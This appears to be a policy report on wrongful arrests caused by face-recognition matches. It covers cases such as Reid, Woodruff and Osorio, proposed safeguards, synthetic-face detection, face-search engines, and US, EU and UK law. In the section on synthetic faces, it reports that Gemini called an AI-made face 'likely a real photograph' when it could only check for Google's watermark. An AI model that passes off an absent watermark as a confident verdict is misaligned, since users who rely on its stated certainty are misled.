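| Randal Reid | His driving licence photograph | Phone records from Georgia |
| Robert Dillon | A restaurant employee's choice from a line-up | Evidence that he was at work |
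| Angela Lipps | Her social media pictures and driving licence | Bank records from Tennessee |
| Jalil Richardson | The victim's choice from a line-up | Time sheets from North Carolina |
| Jason Killinger | His driving licence photograph | Fingerprints |

The entries in the middle column are all judgements about a face, unlike those in the right-hand column. The police had apparently confirmed that each person resembled the culprit, which the search had already established.

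In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2025) concludes that police cannot be trusted with face recognition at all. The wrongful arrests show that a warning printed on a search result won't restrain a detective who believes he has found the culprit. They are weaker evidence that an enforced rule would fail, because supervisors, prosecutors and judges approved several of these cases without asking for any evidence besides the likeness.

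### What should count as corroboration?

The odds can be used to set a standard for how much other evidence is needed. In the earlier example of a search without a threshold, the top candidate had a 9% chance of being the right person. To raise that to 95%, the other evidence has to multiply the odds by about 190. A reviewer's approval and a witness's choice together raised the chance only to 28% when both were judging the same likeness.

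Records can do much more, as the phone record did when it raised the same candidate's probability of being the culprit to 89%. Suppose that 30% of robbers had paid by card in the shop earlier that day, and only one lookalike in 1,000 had. A card payment would multiply the odds by 300 and raise his probability to about 97%. Living near the crime raises the odds less, but it is easy to check. If 80% of culprits and 5% of lookalikes in a statewide gallery live within an hour's drive, the odds are multiplied by 16, and his probability rises to about 61%. These multipliers are illustrative, and those for two records can be combined only if one record doesn't largely imply the other. For example, a man who lives next to the shop is likely to have both a phone signal and a card payment there.

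A usable rule would require three things before a line-up or an arrest:

- The officer writes down at least one fact that connects the person to the crime, does not depend on his appearance and would rarely be true of a lookalike, such as a phone location, a payment, a number plate or a fingerprint.
- The officer looks for records that would place the person elsewhere, such as work shifts, travel or bank transactions, and writes down what they show.
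- The warrant request states that a face search produced the suspect, how many candidates it returned and what evidence points away from him.

Checking for an alibi probably gives the most protection for the effort. If half of all innocent candidates have a work or phone record that clears them, the check prevents half of the wrongful arrests, sometimes with one call to an employer. It protects people without regular jobs much less. Asking the suspect also helps, though it warns a guilty one.

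Officers need to collect these records before the line-up, because a witness who picks a lookalike may from then on remember his face as the culprit's. An officer who collects the records after an identification may also interpret them to fit it, for example by accepting a phone signal ten miles away as close enough. Detroit's settlement with Williams includes a similar rule.

Some crimes will go unsolved under this rule. If a thief leaves nothing but his face on a video and no record connects anyone to the theft, the police would have to stop. That seems acceptable for shoplifting. Detectives investigating a murder usually have other evidence, so the rule would hinder them less.

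No police force has tested such a rule in a trial. The support for it comes from the arithmetic and from cases in which a single record would have cleared the suspect, and those cases overrepresent people with good alibis.

### Better reviewers and blind reviews

The best-supported change to the review is using trained examiners. Trained examiners made fewer false matches than passport officers on candidate lists from a real search, although they still gave the wrong answer on 31% of the lists. A force with few examiners could save them for cases likely to lead to an arrest.

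Hiding the similarity scores should also help, because made-up scores swayed people in experiments. But if the list stays in order, a reviewer may still favour the face at the top, as the fingerprint examiners did. Software could shuffle the candidates and show them one at a time. It should also hide their criminal records.

A second reviewer helps most when they don't know what the first decided. Suppose each reviewer approves 75% of correct matches and 25% of false ones. If they judge independently and both approve, the odds of a correct match rise ninefold, and the top candidate's chance of being the right person goes from 9% to 47%. If the second reviewer copies the first half the time, the odds rise only about fourfold, and the chance reaches 29%. People also tend to be fooled by the same lookalikes, so even two reviewers who never speak would raise the odds less than ninefold.

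The British procedure is closer to the copying case. An operator confirms a match before passing the picture to the investigating officer, who therefore knows that a trained colleague has accepted it. To make the officer's check independent, the operator could send several candidates without marking which one she chose.

Stricter review also misses more culprits. In this example, one reviewer rejects 25% of correct matches, and two independent reviewers who must both approve a match reject 44%.

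Few reviewers learn how often they are wrong. A force could measure this by adding photos of people who could not have committed the crime, such as those who were in prison that day, to the candidate lists. These photos would need to resemble the probe as closely as the real candidates do, or reviewers would spot them. When a reviewer picks one, the force can count the mistake and tell her about it, which gives her the feedback that the passport officers lacked.

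The standard advice is that the officer who runs a line-up should not know which person is the suspect, but both detectives in Williams's case knew. Greathouse and Kovera, two American psychologists, tested this advice in 2009 with staged crimes. A witness's choice of the suspect was about twice as strong a sign of guilt when the person running the line-up did not know who the suspect was.

A blind line-up doesn't solve the problem of the lookalike, though, since it only stops the officer from steering the witness.

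### Rules for the pictures that go in

A ban on poor or altered probe images targets mistakes that later checks rarely catch, because a reviewer who compares a candidate with an invented face has no accurate picture of the person being sought. There is strong evidence that bad images cause errors, but much less evidence that rules against using them change what people do.

Rite Aid's staff regularly broke the company's rule on image quality, and some American police departments allowed searches using artists' sketches. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that Police Scotland had no policy specific to searches of recorded images, although its staff knew of the Home Office's technical guidance.

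The UK regulator audited five police forces in 2026 and found that their compliance with data protection rules was weaker for searches of recorded images than for live cameras (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). It asked forces to get images from appropriate sources, keep clear records of where they came from and check the accuracy of their systems (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). These requests are sensible, but an image from a proper source, such as a shop's own camera, can still be too blurred to search or have passed through an AI tool before reaching police.

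An auditor could enforce a ban on altered search photos only if the police kept the original file, the version they searched and a list of the changes. Cropping and rotating do no harm, since the software does both anyway. The ban should cover any tool that adds detail, including those that sharpen a face, turn it to face the camera or fill in what a mask covered. It can't cover every alteration, because many phones sharpen pictures automatically.

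The minimum image quality for a search should depend on the software. Recent algorithms can sometimes recognise a face in full profile, so a blanket ban on profile views would rule out searches that now work. A minimum number of pixels between the eyes, set by testing the algorithm in use, would make more sense.

Gallery pictures need rules as well. Futurescot reports that a software problem led Police Scotland to capture custody photographs below the recommended size and then compress them so heavily that they were unsuitable for face searches on the national database. If a culprit's only picture is one of these, a search is likely to miss him and can still return strangers. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, called for "extreme caution" over any attempt to uncompress the photographs. A program that guessed the lost detail would put partly invented faces in the gallery.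 Almost 98% of searches in the Scottish review produced no lead. This isn't comparable with the 74% for British police, which is the share of searches that returned a face, whether or not a reviewer thought it was right.

### Can software tell that a face is synthetic?

Google's SynthID puts an invisible watermark in pictures made with Google's AI tools, and Google's chatbot Gemini can check for it. Gizmodo gave Gemini one of the AI-made pictures of the agent who shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and Gemini replied that it was "likely a real photograph, not AI-generated". The picture came from another company's tool, so it had no Google watermark.

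A detected watermark is strong evidence that a picture is synthetic, but a missing one is only weak evidence that it is real. Suppose half the pictures people check are AI-made, Google's tools made 30% of those, and the detector never misses a Google watermark. A picture without the mark would still have a 41% chance of being AI-made. Gemini could have reported only that it found no watermark. Instead, it gave an opinion on the picture that a worried user could easily have mistaken for a test result.

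A provenance record shows how a file was made or changed. Under a standard called Content Credentials, a camera or editing program signs this record and attaches it to the file. A screenshot doesn't include the record, and most pictures that spread on social media are copies of copies. The records are therefore more useful to police, who can ask a shop for the original file, than to someone who finds a face on X.

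Other detectors look for traces that generators leave in the pixels. Their flags are less reliable when synthetic pictures are rare. If a detector flags 90% of synthetic pictures and 5% of real ones, and one upload in five is synthetic, about 82% of the pictures it flags are synthetic. If only one upload in 100 is synthetic, that share is about 15%, and most of the people it turns away have submitted real pictures.

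These methods help only people who don't know that AI generated the face. The users who asked Grok to remove the agent's mask knew this, and so do the volunteers at ICE List. They need to understand that the lower half of the face is a guess, and no watermark can show that. In Minneapolis, fact-checkers had more success by finding the original video.

### Controls on face-search engines

Members of the public can use search engines like PimEyes without a reviewer, a supervisor or a judge, so the company's own controls matter more. In the earlier model of searches with invented faces, even a threshold a thousand times stricter prevented only 37% of the accusations. A threshold protects people well only when the expected number of strangers wrongly matched per search is far below one. For an index of a billion faces, this requires a false match rate closer to one in a trillion than one in a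 billion. At that rate, many ordinary photographs of the right person would score too low to appear.

The engine could also warn the user and withhold the links when the top results show many different people, a sign that it has not found the person in the probe photo. A search for someone with only one picture online would sometimes fail this test, so the engine would also withhold some correct results.

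Refusing synthetic uploads would help only modestly. In the earlier example, where one upload in five was invented, a detector as good as the one above would raise the share of matches that include the right person from 49% to about 58%. The remaining mistakes come from real photographs of people who aren't in the index. PimEyes accepted the invented portraits that Ridgway and Malevé uploaded and the AI-completed faces that ICE List's volunteers used in their searches.

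PimEyes lets people ask it to hide their faces from its results. To do that, the company has to run a face search for each person who asks, which means choosing another threshold. If the threshold is too strict, some of that person's pictures stay visible, and if it is too loose, the engine hides other people's. Opting out can protect one person from an accusation, but few people do it before they have a reason to. If 5% of the people in an index of a billion opted out, the chance that an invented face matches somebody at a false match rate of one in a billion would fall only from 63% to 61%. If the engine had no threshold and always showed the most similar faces, the chance would not fall at all, because the next most similar person would take the place of anyone who had opted out.

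Limits on who may search could prevent more accusations. PimEyes has told users to search only for their own faces, but the ICE List volunteers' searches show that this instruction does little to restrain them. In 2023 it began blocking searches for children's faces, a rule that software can enforce by estimating age. To check that users are searching for themselves, the site would have to compare the uploaded photo with a live picture from the user's camera. That would stop most searches for strangers, including those by journalists and by people trying to identify a fraudster.

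Clearview AI agreed in a 2022 legal settlement to stop selling its database to most private American companies. That reduces the number of people who could use it to accuse someone publicly, but a detective using Clearview was responsible for Randal Reid's six days in jail. A company that sells to the police could require a case number for each search, keep the photo searched, and suspend agencies that make arrests without other evidence, though the agencies would have to accept its oversight.

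### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Strangers on the candidate list | Strong, from laboratory tests | British police reversed theirs after a month |
| Newer algorithm | Strangers on the list, and unequal error rates | Strong for good photographs, weak for poor footage | The UK database ran an old version while a newer one was available |
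| Lead-only rule | Arrest on a match alone | Weak | Officers in Detroit and Reno arrested people without independent evidence |
| Independent records before a line-up | Acting on a lookalike | Good in past cases, but no trial | The officer in Dillon's case allegedly left contrary evidence out of the warrant request |
| Trained examiners | Reviewer accepts a stranger | Moderate | Wrong on 31% of lists in the passport test |
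| Hidden scores and shuffled lists | Reviewer defers to the software | Moderate, from experiments | Reviewers can still be swayed by a candidate's record |
| Two independent reviewers | One reviewer's mistake | Moderate | The second reviewer often knows the first one's decision |
| Blind line-up | Officer steers the witness | Moderate | The lookalike still stands out |
| Rules on probe quality and editing | Searches with unusable or invented faces | Strong on the harm, weak on compliance | Rite Aid staff ignored the company's standards |
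| Watermarks and provenance records | Mistaking a synthetic face for a photograph | Strong if present, weak if absent | Gemini called an AI-made face likely real |
| Refusal of synthetic uploads | Searches that cannot find the right person | Weak | PimEyes returned results for invented faces |
| Opt-outs | Accusations against people who opt out | Weak | The next most similar person takes their place |
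| Limits on who may search | Accusations by the public | Weak | The police search on Clearview that led to Reid's arrest |

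## What do courts and laws require before anyone acts on a match?

Courts and legislatures can impose heavier consequences for a careless face match than a police force's own rules do, such as damages against the officer or the collapse of the prosecution.

### Probable cause and qualified immunity

In the United States, police need probable cause to arrest someone. They have it when the facts they know would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. The standard comes from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court has described it as a "fair probability" and has refused to put a number on it, though courts generally accept that the probability can be below 50%.

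To get a warrant, an officer describes the evidence in a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause. The judge sees only what the officer chose to include. If the officer deliberately or recklessly lied or left something out, a court hearing a later lawsuit can correct the affidavit and decide whether it would still have shown probable cause. In Randal Reid's case, the correction would have replaced "a credible source" with "a face search result".

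Qualified immunity is a major obstacle to such lawsuits. An official who violates someone's constitutional rights pays no damages unless the right was "clearly established" at the time, which usually means that earlier rulings had dealt with similar facts. Few courts have ruled on arrests that followed a face search, so an officer can often argue that no ruling had warned him. Some officers lose this argument. Law Officer's *9th Circuit Denies Qualified Immunity to Kent Officer Over Warrant Affidavit Omissions* (2026) describes an officer who lost over omissions from a warrant affidavit, but that case did not involve face recognition and set no precedent.

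### Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky

On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a face search on a still from the bank's camera. It returned Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska and had an old booking photograph on file, and another man, who had a Facebook profile. The lawsuit gives no reason why Kilmer chose Osorio, according to the newsletter *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026).

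Under the Florence police department's policy, a match is only a lead and cannot establish a suspect's identity. Kilmer applied for a warrant anyway and wrote that he had used "investigatory tools", without mentioning face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025, and he spent 15 days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska.

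Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case and denied Kilmer immunity at this stage. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes him as writing that police cannot arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to think a judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. Uniting Now reports that Meredith compared an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, and considered the mistake obvious enough for the lawsuit to go ahead.

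It is harder to say whether a match alone could ever establish probable cause. About 199 in 200 alerts from London's police cameras were right, which is far above any plausible reading of "fair probability". In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug-sniffing dog's alert can provide probable cause if the dog has performed well in proper tests, and a police force could make the same argument for its software. But the software would have to be tested on searches like the one the police ran. In the earlier example, the top candidate from a search without a threshold had a 9% chance of being the culprit. Kilmer's search returned two men for one picture, so at least one of them was wrong. A judge who reads only that "investigatory tools" identified a man can't tell whether the man has a 9% or a 99% chance of being the culprit.

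Meredith's ruling came early in the case, when a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the evidence may show that he did more than the lawsuit alleges. The ruling does not bind other judges, and an officer denied immunity can usually appeal before trial.

Police need only "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than the one for an arrest, to stop someone briefly. Laperruque (2026) warns in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that software is starting to supply that suspicion too. His example is a US Border Patrol program that uses driving patterns to flag cars for officers to pull over.

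### Porcha Woodruff, Detroit

A Michigan judge had reached the opposite result 15 months earlier, in a case where police had more than the match to go on. These facts come from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

In January 2023, an armed man stole a driver's car in Detroit after the driver had spent several hours with a woman who seemed to be an accomplice. The next day a woman returned the driver's phone to a petrol station. Detective LaShauntia Oliver sent pictures of her from the station's cameras for a face search, which produced 73 candidates. An investigator chose one, Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues reviewed his choice. The driver then picked Woodruff from a line-up that used an eight-year-old mugshot of her.

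Police had evidence pointing to someone else before the line-up. The victim had said the woman was called Trinidad. A man police caught driving the stolen car looked at a picture of her, gave the same name and said he was her Facebook friend. There was also reason to doubt the victim's memory, since he had said he felt very tired and passed out after drinking with her.

Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. Oliver realised at once that Woodruff was the wrong woman but believed she couldn't disregard a valid warrant, and a magistrate told her that only a prosecutor or judge could dismiss it. Police released Woodruff that evening, but the charges remained for another 19 days.

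Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver on every claim in August 2025, ending the lawsuit without a trial. This win for the police was stronger than Osorio's because it came after both sides had gathered evidence. The main difference between the cases is the victim's identification. Federal courts in that region, which also covers Kentucky, usually accept an eyewitness's identification as probable cause unless police had reason to doubt it.

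The ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024) describes the opposing argument that the false match tainted the whole investigation, including the line-up. Statistically, the ACLU has the better case, because a witness's choice adds little evidence when software has picked the suspect for looking like the culprit.

Woodruff's lawyer said she would appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The *Ohio v. Tolbert brief* (2026) from NACDL, the association of American criminal defence lawyers, cites her case in an Ohio appeal, alongside research on blurred pictures. In Jason Killinger's case, the Nevada judge also sided with the officer on the arrest, granting him immunity.

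### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Besides paying him, the city accepted rules that a court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.
- Police may not put someone in a line-up because of a face search unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime.
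- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit its earlier face recognition warrants.

The second rule would have kept Woodruff out of the line-up, unless the police had found some other evidence against her.

There is little evidence of the settlement's effects. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no searches in violation of policy between January and 17 August 2025. The department made this count itself, and it covers only searches, while the three known wrongful arrests in Detroit were caused mainly by how officers used the results. All three happened before the settlement, but Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the department was already changing its procedures in August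 2023. Any later fall in errors might therefore have happened without the settlement.

### Telling the defendant about the search

American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that favours the defendant and could change the outcome. It is less clear whether this duty covers face searches. Police call the result a lead, and prosecutors may never mention it at trial.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used FACES, Florida's face search system, to identify Willie Lynch as a drug seller. Lynch wanted the photographs of the other candidates the search returned. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court ruled against him because he could not show that those people looked like him, which is hard to do without the photographs.

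A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). A face search by New York police had produced Francisco Arteaga's name after a robbery at a phone shop, and witnesses then picked him from photographs. The court held that he was entitled to information about the software, its error rates, the pictures and how the analyst ran the search. He could use it to argue that someone else was the robber or that the police had investigated badly.

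*Arteaga* does not bind courts in other states. A defendant can also use such a right only if he knows about the search, and the affidavits in Reid's and Osorio's cases did not mention the searches. Disclosure can also change a judge's early decisions in a case. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona judge who found no probable cause in a drink-driving case after learning that the officer had used AI to help write the arrest report.

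### State laws

By the end of 2024, about 15 American states had laws on police use of face recognition. These four show the main approaches:

| State and year | Rule on acting on a match | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2020 | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause | Police must tell defendants about the search before trial and may not search with sketches |
| Maine, 2021 | A match does not establish probable cause without other evidence | Police need probable cause to believe that the unknown person committed a serious crime before they can request a search |
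| Virginia, 2022 | Police may not cite a match in an affidavit to show probable cause | The algorithm must have found the right person at least 98% of the time in a NIST test |
| Maryland, 2024 | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause and needs independently obtained evidence | Police may use it only for listed crimes and must disclose it to the defence |

A "sole basis" rule would not have helped Woodruff, because the victim had also picked her from a line-up. Maryland's wording is stricter, but its courts would have to decide whether a line-up that follows a face search counts as independent evidence.

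Virginia's rule stops a judge from relying on a match, but it may also keep her from learning how the police found the suspect. The state's 98% requirement sets a minimum hit rate but does not limit how often the software matches photos of different people.

New Jersey may be next to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. A committee of its legislature has advanced a bill that would do so, according to ID Tech.

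### The European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned one source of false accusations, the sale or use of AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping face images from the internet or CCTV. The wording seems to allow a company that stopped collecting pictures before the ban to keep selling searches of its old database.

The Act also bans police from identifying people with live cameras in public places, except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow it, and a judge or an independent authority must approve it, within 24 hours in urgent cases. Police may not make a decision with adverse legal consequences for someone based only on the system's output.

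The rules for searching with a recorded picture are looser. Police looking for a suspect must ask a judge or another authority for approval within 48 hours, unless they are first identifying a possible suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. This exception probably covers the most common police search, which uses a still image of an unknown thief. Here too, police may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the output alone.

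Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two trained people must separately verify it, but the Act does not require the second to be unaware of the first one's decision. EU or national law can exempt the police from this two-person check on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

The duties for high-risk systems, including the two-person check and the rules for recorded pictures, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The bans on scraping and on most live identification by police still apply.

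### Britain

Police in England and Wales can arrest someone without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion and the arrest is necessary. That is a lower standard than probable cause. But there is no qualified immunity, so a force sued for wrongful arrest has to justify the arrest.

No act of Parliament deals specifically with face recognition, according to POST in 2026. Police rely on common law, general statutes, codes of practice and their own policies. A government consultation on a new legal framework to replace what POST calls a "patchwork" closed in February 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had recommended a single comprehensive framework in May 2025. In January 2026, before any such framework was in place, the Home Office announced 40 new live camera vans to extend the technology to every police force in England and Wales.

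The ICO, one of several regulators that share oversight, learned of the bias in the national database's software only about a week before it commented publicly on 5 December 2025. It asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity" so that it could consider its next steps. It announced no investigation in that statement, although it can order public bodies to change how they handle personal data. In January 2026, police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case where, according to POST, the search technology was implicated.

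### A private person who names a stranger

Most of these rules were written for police or companies. They do much less to restrict someone who uploads a photo of a stranger's face to a search engine such as PimEyes and posts a name.

| Rule | Police | Shops and face-search companies | Private person who posts a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Yes | Generally no | No |
| US state laws on police face recognition | Yes | Generally no | No |
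| EU AI Act | Yes, some of it from December 2027 | Yes | Not for personal use |
| EU and UK data protection law | Yes, under separate rules | Yes | Yes, once the post is public |
| Defamation law | Seldom | If they publish a false accusation | If the accusation is false |

Osorio and Woodruff sued under a federal law that covers only people who act "under color" of state law, meaning with official authority. It usually does not cover a casino or a volunteer who passes a wrong name to the police, but it does cover an officer who acts on that name.

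Data protection law in the EU and Britain exempts purely personal and household activities. The EU's highest court decided in 2003 that this exemption does not cover a website open to everyone, so a person who publicly names a stranger online is probably bound by the law. In theory, the victim can demand that the poster delete the name and can claim compensation, but regulators have mostly pursued the companies that collect the pictures. American privacy suits often target these companies too, including one against Clearview AI discussed in SCOCAblog's *Using Proposition 11 to revive California's privacy right*.

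Defamation law fits a false accusation best. In England, the victim must show serious harm to his reputation, and the accuser must then prove that the claim is true or rely on another defence. In the United States, an ordinary person must usually prove that the claim was false and that the accuser was at least negligent. Naming someone because his face resembles an AI-made one seems negligent. A public figure must prove that the accuser knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it.

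After the Minneapolis shooting, the gun-shop owner Steven Grove would therefore probably have had a stronger claim than the newspaper publisher who shares his name. But a post that only asks "Is this him?" might escape liability. American law also generally protects social media companies, and often users who repost, from claims over what somebody else wrote. Grove would have to sue whoever first wrote the accusation, and nobody has established who that was.
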